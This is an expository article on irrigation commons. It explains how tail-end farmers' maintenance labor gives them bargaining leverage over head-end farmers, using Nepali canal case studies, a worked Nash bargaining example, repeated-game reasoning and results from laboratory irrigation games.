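# Downstream maintenance labor as bargaining leverage over upstream irrigators

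## Why head-enders and tail-enders depend on each other

A gravity-fed irrigation canal takes water from a river at a point higher than the fields, so the water runs downhill to them. Farmers near the intake, called head-enders, can take water first, and those far down the canal, called tail-enders, get what is left. In a dry month the head-enders could soak their own fields and leave the tail-enders with nothing, but on many canals they let much of the water pass.

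In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) argue that head-enders take less water than they could because they need tail-enders' labor to maintain the canal and keep water flowing at all. This need gives tail-enders leverage, since they can win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold their labor.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, studied how people share fisheries, forests and water, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009. Roy Gardner was an economist and game theorist at the same university. They opposed a view that goes back to the biologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders on an open pasture will ruin it, since each gains from adding another cow while all bear the damage. Cole and McGinnis recount in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* that Hardin saw two solutions: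 turn the pasture into private property, or have the government control who uses it. Many analysts favored government control and concluded that users cannot govern a commons without the state.

*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, by Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, describes a common assumption that irrigation needs a central authority because head-enders and tail-enders differ so much in position and influence. Most researchers also assumed for years that states ran irrigation, until fieldwork in Nepal in the 1980s overturned that belief, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI, 2023). In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) argued against Hardin that field evidence shows ruin is not inevitable, but granted that some commons dilemmas continue unabated. Tail-enders' labor may help explain why some irrigation systems avoid ruin.

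### From the intake to the last field

Martin and Yoder (1988), in *A comparative description of two farmer-managed irrigation systems in Nepal*, followed two canals in the western hills over 20 months in 1981–83. The longer one, the Thulo Kulo ("large canal"), begins at its headworks, a pile of brush, stones and mud that the farmers build across a small stream to push water into the canal. It then runs 6.5 kilometers along steep hillsides and cliff faces to the rice terraces. There, a weir with rectangular notches splits the flow among smaller canals in fixed proportions set by the widths of the notches. The farmers on each smaller canal divide its water among their fields, taking timed turns when there is too little for everyone at once. A full round usually lasts 36 hours, so that a farmer who irrigates at night in one round irrigates by day in the next.

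The farmers' year on the canal starts with a meeting in mid-May, where they plan the repairs, go over the rules for the coming season and elect new officers if they want them. In late May and June, they spend two to three weeks getting the canal ready for the monsoon rice. They mend the diversion and the canal walls, dig silt and weeds out of the entire length, and line leaky stretches with clay.

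Monsoon floods break the diversion, and heavy rain sends landslides onto the canal, blocking the water until somebody digs it out. The Thulo Kulo's members pay two men to walk the canal every day of the season and look for damage. The members also form seven groups, each on call for one day of the week. In a major emergency, every household must send a man, and the work sometimes continues by lantern light until the water runs again. Winter wheat and spring maize need much less work, although in April the stream is so low that the farmers seal the diversion with clay to catch all of the stream's surface water.

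### Two problems on one canal

Tang (1989), in *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems*, a dissertation that drew on 47 case studies from around the world, found that farmers have to settle both how to invest jointly in the system and how to allocate its water. Selfish behavior can wreck either effort. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas (2011), in *Head-enders as stationary bandits in asymmetric commons*, point out that a canal is exposed both to head-enders who exploit their position and to free riders who let others do the digging.

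Head-enders have a large advantage in dividing the water because it reaches them first. A head-ender can open a gap in the bank to flood a field, and a tail-ender can't retaliate in kind. If dividing the water were the only problem, head-enders would have nothing to fear from tail-enders.

Head-enders get water first, but they may need tail-enders' help to build and maintain the canal. A landslide three kilometers above the first field cuts off water to everyone, so being upstream gives head-enders no advantage until the canal is cleared, and tail-enders can help clear it.

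Tail-enders' labor gives them leverage over head-enders only if it maintains a part of the system that head-enders also use. If tail-enders stopped cleaning the last stretch of canal, below everyone else's fields, they would hurt only themselves. On the Thulo Kulo, the shared part consists of the diversion and all 6.5 kilometers of the main canal. On a canal where the first fields lie right next to the intake, the shared stretch is shorter, and tail-enders presumably have less leverage.

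### The argument in four premises

The argument comes to this:

1. Head-enders can take water before anyone else.
2. Head-enders cannot maintain the works alone at a cost they would tolerate.
3. Tail-enders will not work on a canal that brings them no water.
4. Nothing else (hired labor, a machine, a concrete weir) will replace the tail-enders' labor.

Therefore head-enders leave enough water in the canal to keep the tail-enders working.

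In a keynote speech to irrigation specialists, *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Ostrom said that on most canals that farmers run themselves, the farmers near the head do not have enough labor to maintain the system year after year, so the tail-enders "have some real voice".

The first premise is mostly geography, and nobody seriously disputes it. But needing your neighbor's labor does not by itself keep you from taking your neighbor's water. Martin and Yoder also studied the Raj Kulo ("royal canal"), two hours' walk from the Thulo Kulo. Many farmers there said that until 10 or 15 years earlier they had guarded their water day and night, often with a family member asleep beside the opening to their field, even though they worked on the canal together all that time. The guarding ended because a better canal carried more water.

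Arithmetic supports the second premise. In the four years on record, the Thulo Kulo's 105 member households contributed an average total of 2,114 days of labor a year, or about 20 days each. If the top third of households had to do all of it, each would owe about 60 days. Their repairs before the monsoon would take six to nine weeks instead of two or three, which is too long for the rice crop. A third of the farmers might need only a third of the water and could tolerate a leakier canal. That would save them some work, but probably not most of it, because a landslide would block even a small flow.

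The third premise seems too obvious to need evidence, but it establishes only that tail-enders need some water in return for their work. A farmer with no better option might work for rather little. The premises therefore support the conclusion that head-enders share some water, but not that they share it equally. How much they share depends on what each side would have without a bargain, which the formal model covers.

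Farmers on the Raj Kulo openly trade labor for water. In the wheat and maize seasons, anyone whose fields the canal can reach may have water in exchange for one day's work per irrigation. Some farmers also grow rice on a few hectares with water that drains off the members' fields. They do no maintenance and have no right to demand water or influence when it comes. Members said this was because these farmers had never invested in the canal. Their lack of rights fits the argument, since nobody relies on their labor.

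The fourth premise is the weakest. On the Thulo Kulo in 1982, a member who missed a day of routine repairs paid a fine of 10 rupees, close to the local daily wage. That was about enough to hire a replacement, so a single tail-ender gains no leverage by staying home. The organization can also deny water to a member who won't pay. In one of the canal's early years, a man ignored an emergency for several days and refused to pay the fine. The members took his cooking pots and threatened to sell them, and he paid within a day or two.

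Any leverage tail-enders have is therefore collective. The Thulo Kulo has 60 shares. Each share entitles its owner to a sixtieth of the water and obliges the owner to send one worker on every day of routine repair. Replacing one of those 60 workers is fairly easy, but replacing half of them for three weeks is much harder when nearby canals also need workers.

### How much labor a canal needs

Head-enders have little need for tail-enders' labor if the maintenance work is light. In *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, Tang and Ostrom used the 47 case studies to calculate how many days of labor per irrigator each canal required in a year. The average was 2.3 days in seven systems where everyone owed the same amount of work, and 17.7 days in four systems where people owed work in proportion to their land or water. These averages are rough because only eleven cases reported both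 the labor and the rule. The Thulo Kulo and the Raj Kulo are also among the 47 cases, so the rows of this table may overlap.

| Canal or group of canals | Days of labor per irrigator per year |
| --- | --- |
| Seven systems with equal contributions (Tang and Ostrom) | 2.3 |
| Four systems with proportional contributions (Tang and Ostrom) | 17.7 |
| Raj Kulo, average for 1961–84 (from Martin and Yoder) | about 11 |
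| Thulo Kulo, average of four years in 1981–85 (from Martin and Yoder) | about 20 |
| Thulo Kulo in 1983, after a major landslide (from Martin and Yoder) | about 34 |

Tang and Ostrom used their figures to explain why farmers choose one labor rule over the other, and suggested that keeping proportional accounts isn't worth the trouble for two or three days of work. The spread also matters for leverage. At 2.3 days a year, head-enders could do the tail-enders' share themselves and hardly notice, but they would notice the extra work at 17.7 days.

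Averages also hide how much the labor needed varies from year to year. Routine maintenance on the Raj Kulo took between about 930 and 1,450 days of labor in every year on record. Emergency work took 92 days in 1966 and 1,378 in 1979, when construction of a road above the canal began and the damage increased. Head-enders who could just about manage alone in a quiet year would still want the others' labor in a year like 1979.

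Head-enders on the Thulo Kulo did share the water. Martin and Yoder measured the flow twice a day for 97 days of the 1982 rice season. A branch at the head was entitled to 9.5% of the water and got 10.2%, while a branch at the tail was entitled to 21.8% and got 20.6%. These gaps are small for a canal where the people at the top could in principle have taken nearly everything.

This fits the argument, but it fits other explanations about as well. The Thulo Kulo's members own their water as shares that they can buy and sell, the notched weir makes cheating easy to see, and everybody knows about the cooking pots. We can't determine from a single well-run canal which of these explanations accounts for its success.

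### When something replaces the labor

If the fourth premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose a government or donor builds permanent headworks, a concrete or masonry diversion that needs far less yearly repair than one of brush and stone. Head-enders then get their water without much help from anyone, and have less reason to leave any for the tail. Outside funding can have the same effect by paying for repairs that the farmers used to make themselves. Aid to the whole canal can therefore leave tail-enders worse off.

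Ostrom said in the keynote that this had happened on many canals run by government agencies in Nepal. Head-enders there "no longer need the labor contributions of the tailenders", and they water their own fields thoroughly before letting any water pass. The tail-enders' money doesn't help them either, because the agencies do not collect water fees consistently or spend them on the canal whose farmers paid them. In *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action* (1993), Ostrom used similar reasoning about farmers' rules to explain why many donor-funded improvements had backfired. Her evidence for the pattern comes largely from surveys of Nepali canals with and without permanent headworks.

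The keynote contains a second explanation. Farmers with a brush-and-stone diversion have to meet every spring to plan its repair, and at those meetings they also settle who gets water. Permanent headworks remove the need for both the labor and the meetings. If farmers share less water after a new weir goes in, the cause could be lost leverage or the end of those meetings. Ostrom did not think this decline was inevitable. She expected that better structures could help if the builders took account of the farmers' existing rights and rules.

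A partial improvement may leave most of the dependence in place. In 1982 a government department spent about 400,000 rupees on the Raj Kulo, mainly on pipe to carry the water through the stretch where landslides were worst. Two years later the members still put in 1,375 days of labor. A case file last updated in November 2025, the SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal*, reports that the farmers still rebuild the intake every year, although the department has partly reinforced it with cement. It puts the work at 1,500 to 2,500 days a year, a range so close to Martin and Yoder's that it probably comes from them. The file's newer information is that young men and women are leaving the village, so fewer people are available to work on the canal.

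## The bargaining model and when a threat to withhold labor works

A bargaining model can put numbers on how much water head-enders will leave for tail-enders.

Ostrom and Gardner use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to study bargaining between head-enders and tail-enders. Each side decides whether to put resources into maintaining the system, and bargaining can benefit both.

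### A canal that needs 100 days of work

The example here is an illustration made for this reference. Its numbers describe no real canal, and its equations are not Ostrom and Gardner's.

A canal needs 100 days of work a year and carries no water unless all 100 are done. Head-enders can give 60 days, and the other 40 have to come from tail-enders or hired workers. A farmer loses 1 for each day spent on the canal, counting the effort and the chores left undone at home, while head-enders pay a hired worker *c* a day. A working canal carries 300 units of water. Each group values its first 150 units at 1 each. Head-enders can use more, perhaps by flooding their fields more deeply, but each extra unit is worth only 0.5 to them. Tail-enders have no use for more than 150 units.

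The tail-enders choose whether to work. The head-enders choose how many units, *x*, to let past their fields, and whether to hire workers instead.

Suppose the two sides can't agree. The tail-enders stay home, and the head-enders hire 40 days of labor and keep all the water, which is worth 225 to them (150 for the first half and 75 for the second). Subtracting 60 for their own work and 40c for wages leaves them with 165 − 40c. The tail-enders do no work, get no water and end up with 0. These two amounts are the disagreement payoffs, meaning what each side gets without a bargain. (If *c* is above about 4.1, head-enders would rather leave the canal dry than hire anybody, so they get 0 as well. This doesn't change the results below.)

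If they agree, the tail-enders work their 40 days and receive *x* units, so they end up with *x* − 40. The head-enders give up *x* units worth 0.5 each to them and pay no wages, so they end up with 165 − 0.5*x*.

The tail-enders therefore gain from a deal if *x* is more than 40, and the head-enders gain if *x* is less than 80c. A bargain is possible between those limits, as long as *x* is no more than the 150 units that tail-enders can use. If hired labor costs less than 0.5 a day, 80c is less than 40 and no bargain is possible.

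The standard way to choose one *x* from the range is a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as never picking a deal when another would make both sides better off. Here the product is (40c − 0.5x)(x − 40), which is largest at x = 20 + 40c. If this formula gives more than 150, the tail-enders get 150.

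| | Hired labor costs 3 a day | Hired labor costs 1 a day | Donated headworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water for tail-enders | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Net value to tail-enders | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Net value to head-enders | 95 | 135 | 165 |
| Total net value | 195 | 155 | 165 |

The tail-enders do the same 40 days of work on the same canal at both wages, and nobody hires anyone. At the lower wage, they get 80 fewer units only because other people would do the job for less. Those units go to fields where they are worth half as much, so the total value falls by 40.

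Nash's rule, as used here, assumes that head-enders have hired workers and running water during bargaining. The canal may instead sit dry until the dispute ends, with head-enders hiring workers only if they give up on a deal for good. Both sides would then get 0 while they bargain, and the wage would matter only if hiring gave head-enders more than the deal does. Tail-enders would get 150 units when *c* is above 1.875 and 80*c* below that. At a wage of 3 they would get 150 instead of 140, and at a wage of 1 they would get 80 instead of 60. They do better under this assumption, but cheap labor still reduces their share.

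### What a gift does to the bargain

Now suppose a donor builds permanent headworks that cut the work from 100 days to 60. The head-enders can do all of it themselves. They keep the 300 units and end up with 165, and the tail-enders get nothing.

Whether the gift raises total value depends on the bargain it replaces. If hired labor cost 3 a day, the total falls from 195 to 165. If it cost 1 a day, the total rises from 155 to 165. The headworks save 40 days of work, worth 40, but send the tail-enders' *x* units to fields where each is worth 0.5 less. The saving exceeds this loss only if the tail-enders were getting fewer than 80 units, which happens when hired labor costs less than 1.5 a day. The tail-enders lose in either case. These totals exclude the cost of construction.

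A smaller improvement causes part of the same loss. If the new structure saves only 20 days, head-enders still need 20 days from the tail. At a wage of 3, Nash's rule then gives the tail-enders 70 units instead of 140. Their net value falls from 100 to 50, and the total falls from 195 to 180, even though the canal needs a fifth less work.

A donor who pays the hired workers has the same effect on the bargain as one who pours concrete, because head-enders care only about what a worker costs them. If the wage is 3 and the donor offers to cover 2 of it, hired labor costs the head-enders 1, and the tail-enders' water drops from 140 units to 60. The offer alone causes this drop, and the donor spends nothing because the head-enders still make a deal with the tail-enders instead of hiring.

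If the donor covers the whole wage, no bargain is possible. The head-enders hire the 40 days, keep all the water and end up with 165, as they did with the headworks. The donor also pays 120 a year for work that the tail-enders would have done at a cost of 40.

Wai Fung Lam, who surveyed irrigation systems across Nepal, concluded that modern headworks increase the bargaining power of farmers at the head, according to Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002) in *Unequal Irrigators*.

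### From a bargain to a rule

Most farmers settle on a rule for sharing water, such as the Thulo Kulo's shares, and follow it for years rather than bargaining over units of water every spring. In *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action*, Ostrom analyzed how farmers choose such rules, both where the farmers are alike and where they differ. She treats the rules as social capital, something useful that people have built up, much as a weir is physical capital. A new weir can deliver less than its builders expected if they ignore the rules.

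The example shows how this could happen. Suppose the farmers share water in proportion to work. The tail-enders do 40 of the 100 days, so they get 120 of the 300 units. At a wage of 3, head-enders end up with 105 under this rule, against 45 if they hired workers, so they have good reason to keep it. At a wage of 1, they would accept a deal only if they gave up less than 80 units, but the rule requires them to give up 120. An equal split is harder to sustain than the proportional rule, because head-enders gain from it only if hired labor costs more than 1.875 a day.

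A new road that brings in cheap workers could turn head-enders against a rule their grandparents welcomed. They might keep following it for a while out of habit or because changing it is hard. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, points out that people make the rules for one situation in another, "deeper-level" situation that has its own rules. If changing the water shares takes everyone's consent, tail-enders can block the change even after head-enders stop needing their labor. If head-enders control the meeting, the rule will give tail-enders little protection.

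### What makes labor hard to replace

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a general account of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In his theory, one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. You depend on me more if you badly want something I control, and less if you can get it elsewhere. In the example, the head-enders want 40 days of work just as badly at either wage, but they depend on the tail-enders less at a wage of 1 because they can get the work elsewhere.

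In Emerson's account, dependence runs in both directions, and tail-enders depend heavily on head-enders for water. He described several ways the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. It can learn to want less of what the stronger party controls, or find another source, as a tail-ender does by digging a well. It can also join with others so that the stronger party can't get what it needs elsewhere.

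How badly head-enders need help depends on the kind of maintenance as well as the wage. The example assumes that 99 days of work produce no water at all, which makes the last 40 days very valuable. That assumption fits a landslide that blocks the whole channel reasonably well, since clearing 60% of it doesn't help much, but it fits leaks and weeds poorly because every day spent on them adds a little water.

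Suppose instead that each day of work brings in 3 units. Without a deal, the head-enders can work their 60 days and get 180 units, which are worth 165 to them, or 105 after subtracting the cost of the work. At a wage of 3 they wouldn't hire anyone, because a hired day would bring them 3 extra units worth only 1.5 in total. Nash's rule now gives the tail-enders 80 units instead of 140, although the full job is still 100 days and hired labor costs as much as before.

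Canal design therefore affects leverage even if the total amount of work stays the same. In related work, David Yu and colleagues (2015) modeled small irrigation systems in *Effect of infrastructure design on commons dilemmas in social-ecological system dynamics*. They found that two design features can push a system into a quite different pattern of behavior: the scale of the works, which sets how much maintenance the system needs before it functions, and how the benefits flow to users.

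A threshold can also work against tail-enders. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that someone with a large enough stake in a shared good will provide it even if they pay the whole cost. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson note that this is likely when a project has large fixed costs that only the wealthy can cover. Head-enders in the example have such a stake. At a wage of 3, they would rather pay for the entire canal than go without it, so they lose money in a strike but keep their crop. If they were too poor to hire workers, they would lose the crop too, and would have to take a strike much more seriously.

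Head-enders might even share water when nobody threatens them, because people who get more water have more reason to maintain the canal. Marchiori (2014), in *Inequality and Rules in the Governance of Water Resources*, asks which division of the water would lead farmers to supply the most water in total. Her model has a large landowner and a small one. Each freely chooses how much maintenance to do, given what the other does, and there is no bargaining. The water supply is

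Z = (e₁^σ + e₂^σ)^(1/σ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two farmers' efforts and σ measures how easily one farmer's effort can replace the other's. When σ is close to 1, an hour of work is an hour of work, no matter who does it. When σ is below 0, the canal needs both farmers' work, and more from one can't make up for very little from the other. Each farmer's harvest then depends on land and water together, and the weight of water in the harvest is α.

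Marchiori finds that the supply-maximizing share for the large landowner, if σ is below 1/(1 + α), is

γ = λ^θ / (λ^θ + (1 − λ)^θ), with θ = (1 − α)σ / (1 − σ − ασ),

where λ is the large landowner's share of the land. Above that value of σ, the large landowner should get all the water. Take α = 0.5 and a landowner with 70% of the land. If the two farmers' efforts replace each other easily (σ = 0.8), supply is highest when the large landowner gets everything. At σ = 0.5 the best share is 70%, the same as the share of land. At σ = −1 it is about 46%, so the small landowner should get more than half the water.

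Two forces produce this result. Giving water to the farmer with more land encourages the most work overall, because water is more productive there. But if the canal needs both farmers' work, this leaves the small landowner with too little reason to do any. The model concerns land, not position along the canal, although Marchiori notes that the same mathematics applies to location if it affects how productive water is. The model also identifies the division that would produce the most water, which isn't necessarily the one that powerful farmers would choose. Still, like the bargaining model, it implies that the easier a farmer's work is to replace, the weaker the case for giving that farmer water.

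### Would tail-enders really stay home?

A strike also dries the strikers' own fields, so head-enders may doubt that tail-enders would go through with it. The threat's credibility depends on what the tail-enders are demanding.

Tail-enders can credibly refuse to work for fewer than 40 units, because the water would be worth less to them than their work. A threat to refuse 60 is less credible, because they would lose 20 by turning down a final offer of that size. In a single season, head-enders who could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer might offer 41 units and get all 40 days of work. If the tail-enders could make the final offer instead, they could demand 150 at a wage of 3. Nash's rule is a reasonable guess when neither side can make the final offer, but many head-enders are richer and better connected than the tail-enders and may well be able to make it.

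Tail-enders also lose more if bargaining breaks down. At a wage of 3, a year without a deal leaves them 100 worse off than the bargain would, compared with 50 for the head-enders. For a family with no savings, losing a season's rice may be much worse than these numbers reflect. Nash's rule gives less to a side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing, so very poor tail-enders would probably get less than 140.

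Tail-enders also have to work before they get any water. Once the canal is working, head-enders could take all 300 units, and the tail-enders can't take back their labor. Tail-enders who expect this won't do the work. If the wage is 3, the head-enders then hire workers and end up with 45 instead of 95, while the tail-enders get 0 instead of 100. Both sides would be better off if the head-enders could credibly promise to share the water.

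Emergencies make such a promise more believable. If a landslide can block the canal in July, head-enders who cheat in June may need help within weeks. Tail-enders have less protection on a canal that needs all its work before the season starts than on one that keeps breaking.

### Does repetition help?

Farmers on a canal usually face the same neighbors year after year, so tail-enders can answer cheating in one year with a strike in the next. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, give the standard condition for this to work. Suppose that a single betrayal ends cooperation forever, a strategy that game theorists call the grim trigger. Cooperation can then last if

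δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where T is the payoff in the year of the betrayal, R is the yearly payoff from cooperating and P is the yearly payoff after cooperation ends. The discount factor δ is how much a player values next year's payoff compared with this year's. Someone with a δ of 0.9 values 100 next year as much as 90 now.

At a wage of 3, head-enders get 95 a year by cooperating. If they let the tail-enders do the work and then take all the water, they get 165 once and 45 a year afterward. They will therefore keep their word if their discount factor δ is at least 70/120, or about 0.58. At a wage of 1, they get 135 a year by cooperating, or 165 once by cheating and 125 a year afterward, so δ must be at least 0.75. A lower wage thus reduces the tail-enders' share and also makes head-enders more likely to break their promise to deliver that smaller share. After the donor builds headworks,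 head-enders get 165 every year whether or not they cooperate, so no amount of patience gives them a reason to share.

In this version the punishment is credible, because tail-enders who expect head-enders to take all the water from now on do best by staying home. But both sides would gain from reconciling after a year or two, and head-enders who expect forgiveness have less to fear.

Repetition doesn't determine how much water tail-enders get, however. The folk theorem, which Li and colleagues also describe, holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves alone. At a wage of 3, tail-enders could get 140 units under one such outcome and 50 under another. A division that barely rewards them could last for generations.

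Tail-enders may also be unable to tell whether a low canal in April means that someone upstream is stealing or that the stream is low. Li and colleagues warn that the grim trigger breaks down easily in this situation, because players can mistake a natural fluctuation for a betrayal and stop cooperating for good. They point to graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offenses, as a more robust alternative. Anderies, in *Environmental variability and collective action*, raises the same worry about irrigation, where the water supply and damage to the works vary from year to year, and studies it with laboratory experiments.

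Watching for theft also takes time. Li and colleagues describe a game by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which a farmer whose turn it is to irrigate can steal extra water, while a downstream farmer waiting for a turn can watch for theft. Watching is a waste of time if nobody steals, but a farmer can gain by stealing if nobody watches, so the game tends to settle into a pattern where some farmers steal some of the time and others watch some of the time.

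In that pattern, a larger fine doesn't reduce theft. Let B be the gain from stealing, F the fine, C the cost of watching, G the watcher's reward for catching a thief and μ the chance that a watcher catches a thief. A thief is indifferent about stealing when the chance of being watched is B/(μF), so doubling the fine lets farmers watch half as often. A watcher is indifferent about watching when the chance of theft is C/(μG), which doesn't depend on the fine. Theft falls if the cost of watching falls or the reward for catching a thief rises. This gives tail-enders a good reason to want a notched weir, and it suggests that even a canal with a fair bargain will have some theft.

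### Can tail-enders act together?

The example treats the tail-enders as one player, but a real tail may consist of 40 households that each owe a day of work. If every replacement worker costs 3, it makes no difference whether the households bargain together or separately, since one bargaining alone would get 3.5 units and 40 of them would get 140. It does make a difference when the first few workers are easier to find than the rest, as on the Thulo Kulo.

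Suppose that 10 workers live nearby and charge 1 a day, while the other 30 would have to come from far away and charge 3. If head-enders bargain with each household separately, they can treat each one as the first to be replaced, which costs only 1. Nash's rule then gives each household 1.5 units of water, for a total of 60. If the households bargain together, replacing them all would cost 100, and they get 120 units, or 3 per household, twice as much as before. This is Emerson's remedy of joining with others, and labor unions gain leverage in the same way.

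Head-enders can buy off individual households. Once they have hired all the nearby workers during a strike, they must pay 3 for the next one. They would rather give a strikebreaker 4 units of water, which is worth only 2 to them. The strikebreaker gains 3 after accounting for the day's work, compared with 2 for each household if the strike succeeds. If enough households reason this way, the strike collapses.

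Tail-enders may be able to hold a strike together if they can punish each other socially. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson argue that social sanctions weaken across group boundaries, and that an irrigation organization covering many villages can rely on them less than one covering a single village. Where the head and tail of a canal are separate villages, tail-enders might be quite good at holding a strike together but still struggle to reach an agreement with the head village. A tail made up of several villages would have trouble both holding a strike together and reaching an agreement.

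"Head" and "tail" are also matters of degree. A farmer halfway down the canal is upstream of half the others. Head-enders need 40 days of labor but can get it from anyone, so they could offer the middle farmers enough water to keep them working and cut off the last fields. In the bargaining model, the last farmers have no special protection. If water reaches them, it may be because the middle farmers can't supply the labor alone or because a rule covers everyone.

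### What happens when farmers can leave

Outside opportunities give tail-enders another form of leverage. Suppose they could leave the canal and earn a total of *u* in town. They would then need more than 40 + u units to make farming worthwhile, and Nash's rule gives them x = 20 + 40c + u/2. At a wage of 1, an outside opportunity worth 20 raises their water from 60 units to 70. But if it is worth more than 40, they would need more than the 80 units that head-enders are willing to give up, so the bargain fails and they leave the canal.

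Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson call such opportunities exit options, and the evidence they review mostly links these options to worse cooperation. In Bardhan's survey of 48 irrigation units in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, places with better links to cities, such as buses or telephones, had worse maintenance, more rule-breaking and more conflict over water. Masako Fujita and colleagues studied 46 systems in the Philippines and found that systems performed worse where more local households did not farm.

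Neither result is much evidence about leverage. The Indian measure covers a whole village, so it doesn't show whether the people who could leave were at the head or the tail. Maintenance could have been worse because tail-enders left, because head-enders lost interest, or because nobody could punish people who had somewhere else to go. A good test of the bargaining model would check whether tail-enders with better outside options got more water per day of work, but neither study measured that.

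In theory, too, inequality has no single effect on conservation. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, modeled two fishers who share a stock of fish and don't bargain. In a version with exit options, each can stay and conserve the stock, stay and deplete it, or deplete it and leave. If outside opportunities grow with wealth but at a slowing rate, a move away from equality reduces conservation, because a poorer fisher's stake in the stock shrinks faster than his opportunities elsewhere. If opportunities grow at an increasing rate, the same move can raise or lower conservation.

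Head-enders can also have exit options, such as a private well or a job in town, and those who do lose less when the canal fails and have less to fear from a strike. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe a similar case in western Rajasthan, where large landowners lost interest in managing the village grazing land once they could grow fodder on private land or buy it. Migration may make hired labor scarcer, which would strengthen the bargaining position of the tail-enders who stay.

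### Buying water instead of earning it

Once headworks make tail-enders' labor unnecessary, they could still offer money for water. In the example, the head-enders now hold 150 units worth 0.5 each to them and 1 each to the tail-enders. Any price in between leaves both sides better off. If all 150 units change hands, total value rises from 165 to 240, the most this canal can produce.

Trade removes the waste, but it doesn't give tail-enders their old position back. If the two sides split the gain from trade equally, the price is 0.75 and the tail-enders come out 37.5 ahead. They came out 100 ahead when head-enders needed their labor and hired workers cost 3 a day, but the comparison is slightly unfair because that bargain involved no money. If the two sides could have used money from the start, the tail-enders would have come out 77.5 ahead before the headworks. The gift would then raise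 the total from 200 to 240 while cutting the tail-enders' gain by more than half.

When hired workers cost only 1 a day, tail-enders who can trade water for money get 37.5 both before and after the headworks. Their labor gave them no special leverage even before the headworks, because hired workers could do the same work at the same cost.

Trading water is harder in practice. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson discuss Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap's study of shrimp fishing in Texas, where payments between individual fishers were impractical to administer, presumably because they were too hard to monitor and enforce. Irrigators on a canal face similar problems. A tail-ender who buys water from one head-ender has to get it past all the others. Many tail-enders would also have to pay before the harvest, in places where credit is expensive or unavailable. Tradable shares and a measuring weir, like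 the Thulo Kulo's, avoid much of this difficulty.

Giving tail-enders a firm right to water before the headworks go in would protect them better than a market alone. Suppose they own the 140 units they get at a wage of 3. After construction they keep the water and no longer have to work for it, so their net value rises from 100 to 140. The head-enders still get 95, and the total is 235. Because the head-enders gain nothing from the new structure, they might oppose it unless the tail-enders took on some of the head-enders' 60 days. Tail-enders used to enforce their claim to water themselves by threatening to withhold labor, but after the headworks go in they need a court, an official or a measuring weir that head-enders can't easily tamper with.

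## Experiments with irrigation games

The bargaining model assumes that head-enders foresee a strike and leave enough water to prevent one. Testing this on a working canal would mean taking away the tail-enders' labor for a few years and observing how the head-enders respond. Researchers have instead used games in which people play the role of farmers for money.

In a typical irrigation game, five players sit in a row along an imaginary canal. Each decides how many tokens to contribute to maintenance, and the total determines how much water arrives. The players then take water in order, starting upstream. A downstream player who gets too little can stop contributing in the next round.

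It is fairly easy to see whether tail-enders contribute less after a bad round, but much harder to tell whether head-enders take less water because tail-enders can stop contributing. A head-ender who simply likes fairness would also leave water for others.

### A canal that wears out every round

Anderies, Janssen, Lee and Wasserman designed one of the more detailed games and ran it with 105 undergraduates at Arizona State University in 2010. They put the students in 21 groups of five, with positions from A at the head to E at the tail. Each of the 20 rounds starts with 40 seconds of text chat. Each player then receives 10 tokens, worth 5 cents apiece, and decides how many to invest in the canal and how many to keep. Finally, the players have 50 seconds to open and close gates that let water onto their fields.

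The canal's condition is a single number that starts at 75, drops by 25 after every round, and rises by 1 for each token invested. At 45 or below, the canal carries no water. At 66, it carries 30 cubic feet per second, which is all the river supplies in the first ten rounds. Keeping the canal at 66 takes 25 tokens a round, and no player can maintain it alone.

A full round delivers 1,500 cubic feet of water. A field earns a maximum of 20 tokens with 500 cubic feet and 15 tokens with 300. If all five players take 300 cubic feet each, their crops earn 75 tokens in total. If A and B each take 500 and C takes what it can of the rest, the crops earn 59, and D and E get nothing.

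Anderies and his co-authors calculated that a fully cooperative group would earn 978 tokens over ten rounds. Selfish players who expect everyone else to be selfish would soon stop investing, and their canal would run dry after round 3. They would earn 575, mostly by keeping their tokens.

No player can maintain the canal alone, but A, B and C can do it together, since they have 30 tokens between them and need 25. If they did this and took all the water they could use, they would average about 21 tokens each per round, compared with 19 each under full cooperation. The tail-enders' tokens help in an ordinary round, but the head-enders can manage without them, so the tail-enders have little leverage. They have more if the canal runs down. A canal that ends one round at 40 starts the next at 15, and 30 tokens would raise it only to 45, where no water flows, so A, B and C would need help from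 at least one tail-ender.

After round 10, the researchers introduced one of four changes in each group. Two varied how much damage the canal suffered, and two varied the river's supply.

| Change after round 10 | Group's tokens per round, rounds 1–10 | Group's tokens per round, rounds 11–20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage of 15 to 35 a round | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Damage of 10 to 80 a round | 77.2 | 70.7 |
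| Water supply of 25 to 35 cubic feet per second | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| Water supply of 20 to 40 cubic feet per second | 79.1 | 69.9 |

In the first ten rounds, the groups invested about 25 tokens a round and earned roughly halfway between what was predicted for selfish players (57.5 a round) and for cooperative ones (97.8). In later rounds, large swings in either damage or water reduced earnings. Earnings rose when damage varied only a little, but the prediction for selfish players in those rounds also rose, from 57.5 to 66.7, so the players may not have cooperated any better.

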